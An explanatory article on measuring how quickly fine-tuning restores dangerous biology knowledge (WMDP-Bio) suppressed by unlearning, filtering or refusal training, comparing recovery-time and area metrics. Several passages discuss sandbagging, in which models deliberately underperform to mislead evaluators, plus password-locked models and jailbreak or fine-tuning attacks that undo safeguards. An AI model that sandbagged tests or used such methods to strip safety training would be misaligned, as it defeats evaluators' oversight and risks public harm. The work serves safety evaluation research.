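# Measuring how quickly fine-tuning recovers hidden dangerous capabilities in AI models

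## Hidden capabilities and how fine-tuning exposes them

Companies that build large language models test them for dangerous capabilities before release. One such test checks for knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, and many developers' safety policies base a decision about safeguards on the result. The test measures the model only as it is when tested. Further training (fine-tuning) can change the score, and the amount needed ranges from a single example to many thousands of training steps.

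*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. A model that scores 27% shows almost no dangerous knowledge on this test, but the score doesn't measure how much work it would take to raise it to, say, 70%. If it would take an afternoon on a rented computer, releasing the model is close to releasing one that already scores 70%. The decision is different if it would take specialists months.

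### What fine-tuning does to a model

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each round of training, a program runs a batch of examples through the model and computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs move away from the wanted ones. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One such shift is a gradient step:

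$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss on the batch, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift. Pretraining, the first and longest phase, repeats this update over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, using far less data.

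In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies worked examples and the model learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The choice between them matters for dangerous capabilities because worked examples require somebody who can already write good answers, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise them.

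Low-rank fine-tuning reduces the computing resources needed for either kind of fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. For a square weight matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the addition is the product of a $d \times r$ matrix and an $r \times d$ matrix. It has $2dr$ adjustable numbers, compared with $d^2$ in the full matrix. With $d = 4096$ and $r = 8$, that is about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

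### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines what it means for a model to exhibit a capability, to possess it, and for that capability to be hidden. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs that represent the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is a reasonable prompt, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not. A capability is hidden from a particular party, such as an auditor, if a prompt that brings it out exists and that party does not know it. The same ability can therefore be hidden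 from the auditor but known to whoever built the model. The researchers created this situation deliberately by training models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password.

On this account, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because somebody may yet find the right prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their definition of "possess" covers only what someone could exploit by querying the model, and leaves out what fine-tuning could easily bring out. For a model whose weights anyone can download, that excludes most of the threat.

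Release decisions therefore need a wider definition, in which a hidden capability is an ability that ordinary testing does not show but modest further training brings out. Elicitation is any attempt, by prompting or training, to get a model to perform a task as well as it can. The definition is useful only if it specifies how much training counts as modest, because with enough data and computation a trainer could teach a great deal to almost any model, and nearly every capability would then count as hidden. This is why researchers measure how fast scores recover.

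### Four reasons for a low score

The most familiar reason is refusal. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, so a model that could explain a dangerous procedure refuses to, and the grader records a failure. How much this lowers a score depends on the format of the test. The standard scoring method for WMDP-Bio takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model has no way to refuse. Models rarely refuse these questions anyway. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, gives a refusal rate of 0.6% on WMDP-Bio for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and reports none for the other models it compares. Refusal is much more likely to explain a low score on questions that call for a written answer.

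A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which testers first measured models on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and then prompted them to hit a chosen target score. Several closed models underperformed markedly. Because they were following an instruction, the result shows that they can lower their scores, but not whether they would do so unasked. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, list other causes of sandbagging, including a developer who wants to fool evaluators and a failed attempt to remove a dangerous capability.

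Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, but fine-tuning can reverse its effect. Li and colleagues applied their own unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Its WMDP-Bio score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, as if the method had removed just one body of knowledge. When they unlearned cybersecurity knowledge from a sister model and then fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text, its score on the matching test recovered. They therefore limit their claim to models that users can reach only through a company's own service.

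Data filtering removes dangerous material before pretraining begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A model that never read the relevant papers scores low because it never learned the material.

Refusal training and unlearning train a model not to show a capability it has learned, while filtering aims to keep the model from learning it. Researchers disagree about how well fine-tuning speed distinguishes a suppressed capability from an absent one. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the inference that slow recovery means the knowledge is missing.

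A single low score can't show which of these explanations is right, because models whose weights differ in these ways can get the same score. The unlearned Zephyr scored 29.3%, and so could a sandbagging model, a filtered model, or a small model trained on little biology.

A model that deliberately underperforms on a multiple-choice test can reveal its knowledge by scoring well below chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from clinical neuropsychology, where examiners use forced-choice tests to catch patients who feign memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers scores near chance, while someone who scores well below it must be recognising the right answers in order to avoid them. On a four-option test of 1,273 questions, about 95% of blind guessers would score between 22.6% and 27.4%, so a score of 10% would be strong evidence of knowledge. However, when the small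 models in that work were told to underperform, they tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct option. If the correct letters are evenly spread, this produces a score near 25%, just as ignorance does.

More effort without training does not reliably help either. In the exercise by Taylor and colleagues, auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and inspecting internal activations, and classified one model in five correctly. When they were allowed to train the models, they classified two in five correctly. Training also raised the scores of some models that were not concealing anything, so a rise after fine-tuning does not prove concealment.

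### Who can fine-tune a model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways outsiders can gain access to a model's dormant capabilities: a leak of the weights, an open release, and a paid fine-tuning service.

An open release gives the most freedom to modify a model, because anyone can download the weights and change them on their own machines, out of the developer's sight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that such releases are irreversible, since nobody can recall public weights. A developer therefore has to consider the fine-tuning methods and computer prices of later years as well as those on release day. Someone who steals closed weights can modify them just as freely.

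A customer of a fine-tuning service has less access to the model than someone who has the weights. The company keeps the weights, trains the model on data the customer uploads, and serves the result. Still, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a demonstration in which ten examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised the safety training of a closed OpenAI model, and argues that restricting open releases does not fix the deeper vulnerability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) agrees that closed models are vulnerable but holds that compromising a model is far cheaper, and irreversible, when its weights are public. The second view seems more accurate, because a company can filter a hosted model's inputs and outputs and can withdraw the model. The low prices cited in this debate are also for undoing refusal training, so they don't indicate the cost of restoring knowledge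 after unlearning or filtering the training data.

The remaining party is the developer or outside auditor who fine-tunes the model to find out what the others could achieve. For open-weight models, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says any worst-case assessment requires this, and adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Many auditors can only query the model, which rules out fine-tuning. Those with more access still need working code and well-chosen settings, which, as Casper and colleagues point out, often take developers weeks or months to arrive at. An auditor with only a few days may well recover less of a hidden capability than an attacker with more time.

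### WMDP-Bio and MMLU as measuring instruments

Most published measurements of recovery use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or a similar test. The full benchmark also covers chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost over $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. To avoid publishing instructions for making weapons, they asked about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or is a component of the hazardous material, and removed whatever experts flagged as sensitive. The biology questions span six topics, including virology, the history of biological weapons and research on enhanced pathogens. One version of the paper lists 1,520 biology questions, but the set in current use has 1,273.

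To check whether the harmless proxy tracks the hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Both before and after unlearning, the models scored about the same on these questions as on the public set. This is decent support for the proxy, though it comes from only two models and one unlearning method.

A model can also do well on the test without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A higher score after fine-tuning might therefore reflect better exam technique rather than recovered knowledge. To address this, they created a subset of 868 questions that excludes every question three other models could answer from the options alone.

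A drop on WMDP-Bio also means little without a control such as MMLU. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from law to physics, so it shows whether a procedure removed biology knowledge or damaged the model more broadly. One of the rival unlearning methods that Li and colleagues tried did broad damage, lowering Zephyr's WMDP-Bio score by about 10 points and its MMLU score by 17. Because MMLU includes some biology, O'Brien and colleagues use a version without the four subjects closest to the filtered material. The same control applies to fine-tuning, since an attacker gains little from a model that has relearned virology but can no longer reason. *TamperBench* (2026), a suite for testing how models withstand tampering, uses MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, for this purpose.

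None of these results measures harm. Li and colleagues say a low score on the test suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to assist an attack, but a high score does not make it dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. Their caution about high scores is well supported. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, four open-weight models score between 78% and 86% on WMDP-Bio, so a small research model that fine-tuning raises from 30% to 60% still scores below models that anyone can download. However, a low score suggests missing knowledge only once testers have ruled out sandbagging and suppression.

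Multiple-choice tests leave out most of the practical work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, is based on the principle that tests should give models tools and cover the successive steps of a pathway to harm. Developers deciding whether to release a model add other kinds of evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines knowledge tests with agentic tasks, refusal tests and a trial of how much the model helps human participants. It also considers barriers to misuse outside the model.

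## Recovery time and other summaries of a recovery curve

A recovery curve plots a model's score on a dangerous-capability test against the amount of fine-tuning. To compare models, researchers usually reduce the curve to one or two numbers. Some report how long the score takes to reach a set level, others how much of a lost ability returns within a fixed budget, and others the area under the curve. Different summaries can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

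### Recovery time

Recovery time is the least amount of fine-tuning at which a model reaches a stated level. Rosati and colleagues define it formally, under the name "loss hitting time". They start from an attack dataset $D_f$ of $N$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a wanted answer $y_i$. The loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on this dataset is an average over the examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{D_f}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

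Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output, and $\ell$ is a non-negative number that grows as the output moves away from the wanted answer. The recovery time is then

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) = \inf\big\{\,t \in \{0,1,2,\dots\} : \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{D_f}(\theta_t)\big] \le \epsilon \,\big\}$$

The weights after $t$ steps of fine-tuning are $\theta_t$, and $\epsilon$ is the loss at which the attack counts as a success. The attack protocol $\mathcal{A}$ specifies which weights the attacker trains, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the step sizes, and how the attacker draws examples. Most protocols involve randomness, for instance in the order of the examples, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}$ is the average over that randomness with the model and dataset fixed. The infimum, $\inf$, is the smallest $t$ that meets the condition,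 and the recovery time is infinite if no $t$ does. The released model's loss has to start above $\epsilon$, so success takes at least one step.

A model with a single weight, which Rosati and colleagues use in one of their proofs, shows how much depends on $\epsilon$ and $\mathcal{A}$. The model outputs its weight $\theta$ whatever the input, the wanted output is $y$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$. A gradient step with learning rate $\gamma$ multiplies the distance between $\theta$ and $y$ by $1-\gamma$, and so multiplies the loss by $(1-\gamma)^2$. If the loss starts at $L_0$, the recovery time is

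$$\tau = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(L_0/\epsilon)}{-2\ln(1-\gamma)} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose $L_0$ is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.05, recovery takes 11 steps. A threshold of 0.005 doubles that to 22. With the threshold back at 0.05, a learning rate of 0.01 gives 115 steps and a learning rate of 0.5 gives 2. The model and the data are the same in all four cases, so a claim that this model "withstands 100 steps of fine-tuning" means nothing until somebody states the protocol and the threshold.

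Language models have no such formula, but their recovery times depend on the same choices. Another protocol might be faster than the one tested, so the measured time may not be the worst-case recovery time, which is the shortest over a whole family of attacks.

Most experiments use a test score instead of the loss because a score is easier to interpret. Even Rosati and colleagues change the criterion between experiments. They use 60% accuracy on the training questions for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, 70% accuracy at sorting news articles by topic for a smaller one, and 75% accuracy together with a loss of at most 0.5 for a tiny third model. Each criterion suits its task, but step counts from different experiments aren't comparable.

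### Steps, examples, tokens, computation and money

Steps are the most common unit but the hardest to compare across studies, since one step may process a single short question or hundreds of long documents. Counting examples instead of steps can reverse a comparison. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 1,172 biology questions, each used once, over 293 steps. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, allowed their simulated attacker at most 50 examples but up to 1,000 steps, so each example would be reused many times. At those limits, the second attack takes more than three times as many steps as the first but uses about 23 times fewer examples. The number of examples is the better measure for an attacker who must pay experts to write each one, while computation matters more to someone with plenty of text and little hardware.

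Measuring recovery time in tokens accounts for the length of the examples. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026), a framework for comparing how well open-weight models withstand fine-tuning, uses attacks of 500 steps with at most 16,384 tokens per step, for a maximum of about 8.2 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on up to 300 million tokens, about 37 times as many.

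A standard approximation turns tokens into computation. Each weight takes part in about six arithmetic operations per token: two when the model produces its output, and four when the training program works out the gradient. For 300 million tokens and a model with 6.9 billion weights, the arithmetic is

$$6 \times (6.9\times10^{9}) \times (3\times10^{8}) \approx 1.2\times10^{19} \text{ operations}$$

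An H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, can perform at most about $9.9\times10^{14}$ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real training programs use only part of that. At 40% utilization, the job would take about 31,000 seconds, or roughly 9 hours, and would cost under $30 at an assumed rental price of $3 per hour. On the same assumptions, one of Dahlgren and Muhamed's 500-step attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 17 minutes. These times are estimates from arithmetic, not measurements of actual runs.

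The estimate also assumes the job fits in the chip's memory. Full fine-tuning with the most popular optimizers needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 110 gigabytes for this model, whereas an H100 typically has 80. An attacker can split the work across several chips, which takes about the same total chip-hours, or choose a simpler optimizer. Rosati and colleagues trained all the weights of a model of this size on one H100.

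Attacks rarely succeed on the first attempt. *TamperBench* used 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack to search for effective training settings. Forty runs at the full 300 million tokens would take about 350 chip-hours and cost around $1,000 at the assumed price. A sensible attacker would use shorter trials, so this is closer to an upper limit than to a typical cost.

None of these sums includes the cost of data or skilled labor. Somebody has to find the text, discard what is irrelevant, write or adapt the training code, and know enough biology to tell whether the model's answers have become correct or only more confident. A week of a specialist's time costs more than the $1,000. These costs can fall sharply once someone publishes a suitable dataset or a working script, because the next attacker gets it for free, but the number of steps and tokens stays the same. Recovery time in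 steps or tokens is therefore useful for comparing models under one protocol, but a poor guide to who could afford the attack.

### Thresholds, gaps, seeds and unfinished runs

For a release decision, the threshold would ideally be the score at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Most experiments use a rounder number, but only a narrow range of thresholds is useful on WMDP-Bio. A model could cross a threshold of 40% or 45% without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% before unlearning, so a threshold of 70% would give an unlearned Zephyr a very long recovery time even if fine-tuning restored everything it had lost.

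Experimenters should also fix the threshold before seeing the curves, because if the curves cross, a threshold chosen afterwards can favour either model. In their news experiment, Rosati and colleagues chose a 70% threshold from a pilot run in one condition, then applied it to all the others.

Testing a model takes time, so researchers do it only at intervals. In the fine-tuning runs on WMDP-Bio, Rosati and colleagues recorded accuracy every 25 steps. They trained the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* three times, with the training questions in a different order each time, and it first reached 60% accuracy on those questions at steps 125, 100 and 125. The strictly filtered model reached the same level at steps 150, 175 and 150. The medians, 125 and 150, are one recording interval apart. A reading of 125 means that the model reached 60% between steps 101 and 125, and a reading of 150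 means that it did so between steps 126 and 150. The real difference between two such runs could therefore be anything from 1 to 49 steps. All three filtered runs were slower than all three unfiltered ones, so the filtered model seems to recover more slowly, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Saving the weights regularly during the attack would help, because testers could later test extra versions from around the point where the model reached 60%.

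The same runs also show that accuracy can fall back below a threshold after first crossing it. The filtered model passed 60% by step 175 in every run, yet its average training accuracy at step 293 was 58.5%. Test scores fluctuate, so a rule that stops at the first score above the threshold may stop on a lucky one. For example, a model whose true accuracy is 45% has about an 18% chance of scoring 50 or more on 100 questions. If testers check it five times with fresh questions, the chance that at least one score reaches 50 rises to about 64%, even though the model hasn't improved. More frequent testing shortens the gaps between evaluations but makes a false crossing more likely.

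Smoothing reduces this problem. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on 80% of the forgotten material and tested them on the other 20%. For the WMDP datasets, it averaged accuracy over windows of ten epochs (passes through the training data) and reported the highest average. Taking the highest value accounts for attacks that run too long and start to damage the model, since an attacker would keep the best version. The highest of many noisy averages still tends to overestimate accuracy, though less than the highest single score does.

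Repeating the attack with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the order of the data and other random choices in training) shows how much recovery time varies by chance. After Rosati and colleagues removed a tiny language model's ability to recognise two news topics, recovery took an average of 252 steps over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 67. With that much variation, a difference of 50 steps between two models would mean little.

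Under the formal definition, recovery time is computed from the loss averaged over runs, which can hide the chance that an attacker gets lucky. Suppose half of all runs reach a loss of 0.2 by step 100 and the other half stay at 1.4 permanently. The average is 0.8, so with a threshold of 0.5 the recovery time is infinite. Yet an attacker who runs the attack twice, for 100 steps each time, has a 75% chance of getting a recovered model. Reporting every run's recovery time and marking the fastest avoids this problem.

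Some runs end before the model recovers. Statisticians call these runs censored, because the recovery time is known only to exceed the budget. In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues attached a small topic classifier to a frozen 160-million-parameter language model and set the classifier so that its output carried no information about the topic. They then trained one matrix for up to 500 steps to restore the ability to classify topics, and varied a scale factor that weakens the effect of each step. There were four topics, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

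| Scale factor | Median steps to 70% accuracy | Final accuracy | Steps implied by the trend (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 136 | 82% | – |
| 0.02 | 306 | 83% | – |
| 0.015 | more than 500 | 66% | about 540 |
| 0.01 | more than 500 | 31% | about 1,200 |
| 0.005 | more than 500 | 26% | about 4,900 |

In this setup, recovery time should grow with the inverse square of the scale factor, and the increase from 136 to 306 fits that rule. The last column extrapolates from it. By that estimate, the entry "more than 500" covers both a model about 40 steps from success and one more than 4,000 steps away. Their final accuracy distinguishes them, so reports of censored runs should include the final score. The right increase in learning rate would exactly cancel any scale factor above zero, and all these runs would then recover as quickly as the unscaled model, in a median of one step.

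Mean recovery time can be misleading when some runs are censored. Suppose three seeds give recovery times of 120 steps, 180 steps and more than 500. Dropping the censored run gives a mean of 150, which makes recovery look faster than it is. Counting it as 500 gives 267, which is only a lower bound. The median is 180 however long the third run would have taken. If two of the three runs are censored at 500 steps, the median is known only to exceed 500.

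Researchers cannot observe an infinite recovery time in an experiment, but they can sometimes prove one mathematically. If the scale factor is zero, the gradient for the trained matrix is also zero, so no number of training steps changes the matrix. This result holds only for an attacker who trains that one matrix, and Rosati and colleagues caution that it does not imply resistance to unrestricted changes to the weights.

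### Fraction recovered and the area under the curve

Fixing the budget and reading off the score avoids censoring, because every run produces a number. To compare models that started at different levels, researchers often convert the score into the fraction recovered:

$$R_b = \frac{s_b - s_0}{s_{\text{ref}} - s_0}$$

Here $s_0$ is the score before fine-tuning, $s_b$ is the score after a budget $b$, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference model, usually the same model before unlearning. Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning and 29.3% after. If fine-tuning brought it back to 50%, the fraction recovered would be $(50-29.3)/(65.5-29.3)$, or 57%.

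The fraction of lost accuracy that a model recovers doesn't show how accurate the model is. A model that unlearning had lowered only to 55.5% would recover half of its lost accuracy by reaching 60.5%, while Zephyr would recover half by reaching 47.4%, which is 13.1 points lower. The fraction also becomes unstable when unlearning barely worked, because the denominator is then close to zero, and it can exceed 1 if fine-tuning adds knowledge the model lacked before unlearning. A model trained on filtered data has no earlier version with the removed knowledge to serve as the reference. The nearest substitute is an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, which few developers can afford to train.

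Measuring recovery at a single budget also ignores the earlier part of the curve, which the area under the curve takes into account. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), the researchers made models forget 400 questions and answers, then fine-tuned them on 40 of these. After 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, they tested the models on all 400 and recorded the probability given to the forgotten answers. They converted each value to a fraction recovered, joined the points with straight lines, and divided the area underneath by the number of intervals. The result is 0 if nothing returns and close to 1 if everything returns at once. Adding their technique to an existing unlearning method lowered the area by an average of 0.101 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.032, and it fell with all three seeds.

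They gave every interval between consecutive tests the same width, so the first step counts as much as the last 32 combined. This can change the area a lot. Suppose a curve stays at 0 until step 16 and has fully recovered by step 32. Its area is 0.21 when all seven intervals count equally, but 0.63 when each is weighted by its number of steps. The first method emphasises attacks that need very few steps, which is reasonable, but two papers that both report a "recovery area" may be measuring different quantities.

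*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a related sum. The researchers retrained unlearned models on the forgotten data for 100 epochs and added up the error rate after each epoch, so a higher total means slower relearning. A model that got everything wrong for 20 epochs and nothing wrong afterwards would score 20, and so would one that got a fifth of the answers wrong throughout. The attacker eventually recovers all the answers from the first model, but recovers most of them from the second after one epoch and never gets the rest.

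Zhang and colleagues report both a recovery area and a recovery time. Their method looks for statements in a model's output that trusted documents don't support, traces them to particular neurons, and trains small multipliers, called gates, that turn those neurons down. They compared it with an established unlearning method, NPO+KL, under matched training settings. Measured by area, a quarter less ability returned after their method (31.5, against 42.0 for NPO+KL). Recovering 90% of the original ability took 820 steps after their method, nearly three times the 290 steps after NPO+KL. Both measures describe the same runs, but a reader who saw only the area would think the difference between the methods was smaller than a reader who saw only the recovery time.

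The two figures for NPO+KL are also hard to reconcile. If the area were the average percentage recovered over the 1,000-step budget, a curve that reached 90% at step 290 and stayed there would average at least about 64% from the last 710 steps alone, far above the reported 42.0. The curve may have fallen after its peak, or the area may use another scale. The appendix with these results gives no formula that would show which explanation is right. The step count is easier to use because its meaning is clear without a formula.

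Zhang and colleagues also tried to recover the forgotten material without training, using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. These recovered 38.4% after unlearning with their method and 53.6% after NPO+KL. A recovery curve that starts from the score under ordinary prompts therefore starts too low, and some of its early rise may reflect material that a better prompt would have recovered without fine-tuning. The 820-step figure is also doubtful because the method uses gates and leaves the original weights untouched. If a developer released the gates as separate parameters, someone who found them could presumably set them to zero and restore the original model without training. The formal recovery time counts only the training steps after any such editing, so Rosati and colleagues ask researchers to report the resources used for editing separately.

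### The tamper resistance integral

All the measures so far concern dangerous knowledge alone. The tamper resistance integral of Dahlgren and Muhamed combines it in one number with general ability, which both attacks and safeguards can damage. At each step $t$ of the attack, safety $S(t)$ is 1 minus the accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and capability $C(t)$ is the average accuracy on three general tests: MMLU, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ARC, a set of science questions. The integral adds up their product over an attack of $T$ steps:

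$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

Dahlgren and Muhamed follow the whole attack because a model that lasts 400 steps before failing is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. They multiply safety by capability at each step and then integrate, rather than multiplying the areas under two separate curves, so that a model gets no credit for being safe at one time and capable at another.

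They tested eleven models from four families. Three were versions of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to which other groups had added defences. They attacked each model in four ways, using different training data for each attack, mostly biology text. Each attack lasted 500 steps. They tested the model at the start and after every 100 steps, using the same 100 questions from each benchmark every time.

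| Model, most resistant first | Added defence | Reported integral |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | none | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | none | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B | representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | none | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | none | 0.277 |
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 0.212 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | none | 0.194 |
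| Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

The reported values don't match the formula. With $T$ equal to 500, a constant product of 0.358 would integrate to 179. Values between 0 and 1 make sense only if the researchers divided by $T$, which turns the integral into the average product over the attack. Dividing doesn't change the ranking as long as every attack has the same length, but an undivided integral from a 500-step attack isn't comparable with one from a 1,000-step attack. TAR, a defence that rehearses tampering attacks during training, ranks last whether its value is 0.145, as in the table, or 0.161, as in the text.

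TAR's average safety was 0.917, which corresponds to about 8% accuracy on WMDP-Bio, far below blind guessing. A model that merely lacked biology knowledge would have a safety of about 0.75. TAR also averaged 14.4% on the general tests, below what guessing would give on four-option questions. The likeliest explanation is that the model often failed to give a usable answer, and the scoring program counted each failure as an error. Dahlgren and Muhamed describe this as a collapse in capability. Their score multiplies safety by general performance, which puts the model at the bottom of the table, although safety alone would have put it near the top.

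Multiplying by capability lowers the score of a ruined model, but a merely weak model can still score higher than a strong one. If a model without safeguards has the same accuracy $a$ on the biology questions and the general tests, the product is $(1-a)\,a$, which is highest at $a = 0.5$. A model with 50% accuracy therefore scores 0.25, while one with 80% accuracy scores 0.16. Even if fine-tuning changed neither model, the integral would rank the weaker one as more tamper-resistant, because the measure mixes a model's starting level with its change under attack. This may partly explain why two small models without special defences head the table, although Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3-Mini may owe its place to carefully made synthetic training data.

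Dahlgren and Muhamed compare defended versions of Llama 3 8B with an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, a later model. A fairer test would compare each defended model with the same model before the defence. The margin is also tiny, with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training, scoring 0.321 against 0.316 for the undefended model. When they halved the number of texts per step in the attack on the undefended model, its score fell from 0.314 to 0.292. This drop of 0.022 is more than four times the defence's lead, and it puts the undefended model below representation rerouting. They call the rankings stable, and the best models did lead in all four attacks. But the four models in the middle of the table lie within 0.024 of each other, so their order means very little.

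*TamperBench* measures harm and capability separately. For each model and attack, it selects the fine-tuned version that gives the most harmful answers among those that lose at most 10% of their original MMLU-Pro score. It scores answers from 0 to 1 by how far the model complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing the answer is. A ruined model can look dangerous on this scale because it agrees to everything, even if its answers are useless, which is the opposite of the error with TAR. The 10% limit removes such cases. Even with the limit, all 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attack. The limit is a judgement call, and relaxing it to 20% raised the measured harm further, most visibly for two of the smaller Qwen3 models. But readers can see the limit and dispute it, whereas multiplying safety and capability into one score hides how much of one was traded for the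 other. Researchers can apply the same condition to recovery time by counting only attacks that keep general ability within a stated tolerance.

### Two curves on which the measures disagree

The choice of summary can decide a comparison between models. In an invented example, two models go through the same 500-step attack and are tested at the start and after every 100 steps. Model A scores 26, 50, 52, 52, 52 and 52%. Model B scores 26, 30, 38, 50, 62 and 70%. Model A reaches 50% after 100 steps but levels off at 52%, while model B takes 300 steps to reach 50% and ends at 70%.

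| Measure | Model A | Model B | More resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to reach 50% | 100 | 300 | B |
| Steps to reach 60% | more than 500 | 400 | A |
| Score at step 500 | 52% | 70% | A |
| Area under the curve, divided by 500 | 49.0% | 45.6% | B |

Moving the threshold by ten points reverses the ranking, and so does using the final score instead of the area. The area also depends on when the testers stop. If both models stayed at their final scores after step 500, model B's average would overtake model A's before step 600, and the area would also rank model A ahead.

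Multiplying safety by general capability makes the result even more fragile. If both models keep a general accuracy of 60% throughout, the average product is 0.306 for model A and 0.326 for model B, so model B looks more resistant. If model A's general accuracy is 65% instead, its average product rises to 0.332 and it looks more resistant than model B, even though its biology knowledge is the same as before.

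The best summary to use depends on how much training an attacker can do and the score at which the knowledge becomes useful. If an attacker can train for only 200 steps, model B is the safer release because it reaches 38%, compared with 52% for model A. For open weights that anyone can train for as long as they like, the highest score matters much more than the early part of the curve, and model B is clearly worse on that measure. Model A's plateau at 52% is reassuring only if a better protocol wouldn't raise it. The area under the curve is the hardest of the four summaries to use in a decision, because an attacker needs a model that works and doesn't care about its average score along the way. If researchers publish the score at every test for every seed, a developer or regulator can apply the threshold and training budget that fit the case.

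## Telling recovery apart from new learning

A recovery curve rises whenever fine-tuning improves the score, whether the model is regaining an old ability or acquiring a new one. If the fine-tuning data contain the answers to the test, even a model with no prior knowledge of biology will eventually pass. Rosati and colleagues measured how quickly their 6.9-billion-parameter models recovered by testing them on the same questions used to train them, so some of the rise was probably due to memorisation.

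The difference matters because an attacker may need only a little harmless text to restore a suppressed capability, but needs the dangerous material itself to teach an absent one. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) object to using recovery time because a step count has no baseline, so it can't show whether unlearning hid the knowledge or removed it. A defence that only slows fine-tuning would also look like removal.

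### The wrapper account

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuning usually adds a small transformation on top of what a model learned in pretraining. They call this transformation a wrapper, and they argue that the abilities underneath it rarely change. This would explain why abilities can return so quickly, since a few training steps could undo the wrapper.

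The main experiment used small models trained on artificial strings of letters. Pretraining taught a model several tasks, including counting the letter *a*, and fine-tuning then taught it to count only the letter *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could count the *a*s and add one. Models that had rarely counted *b*s in pretraining did well only on strings with this regularity, which suggests they had learned the shortcut, a minimal wrapper around their existing ability to count *a*s.

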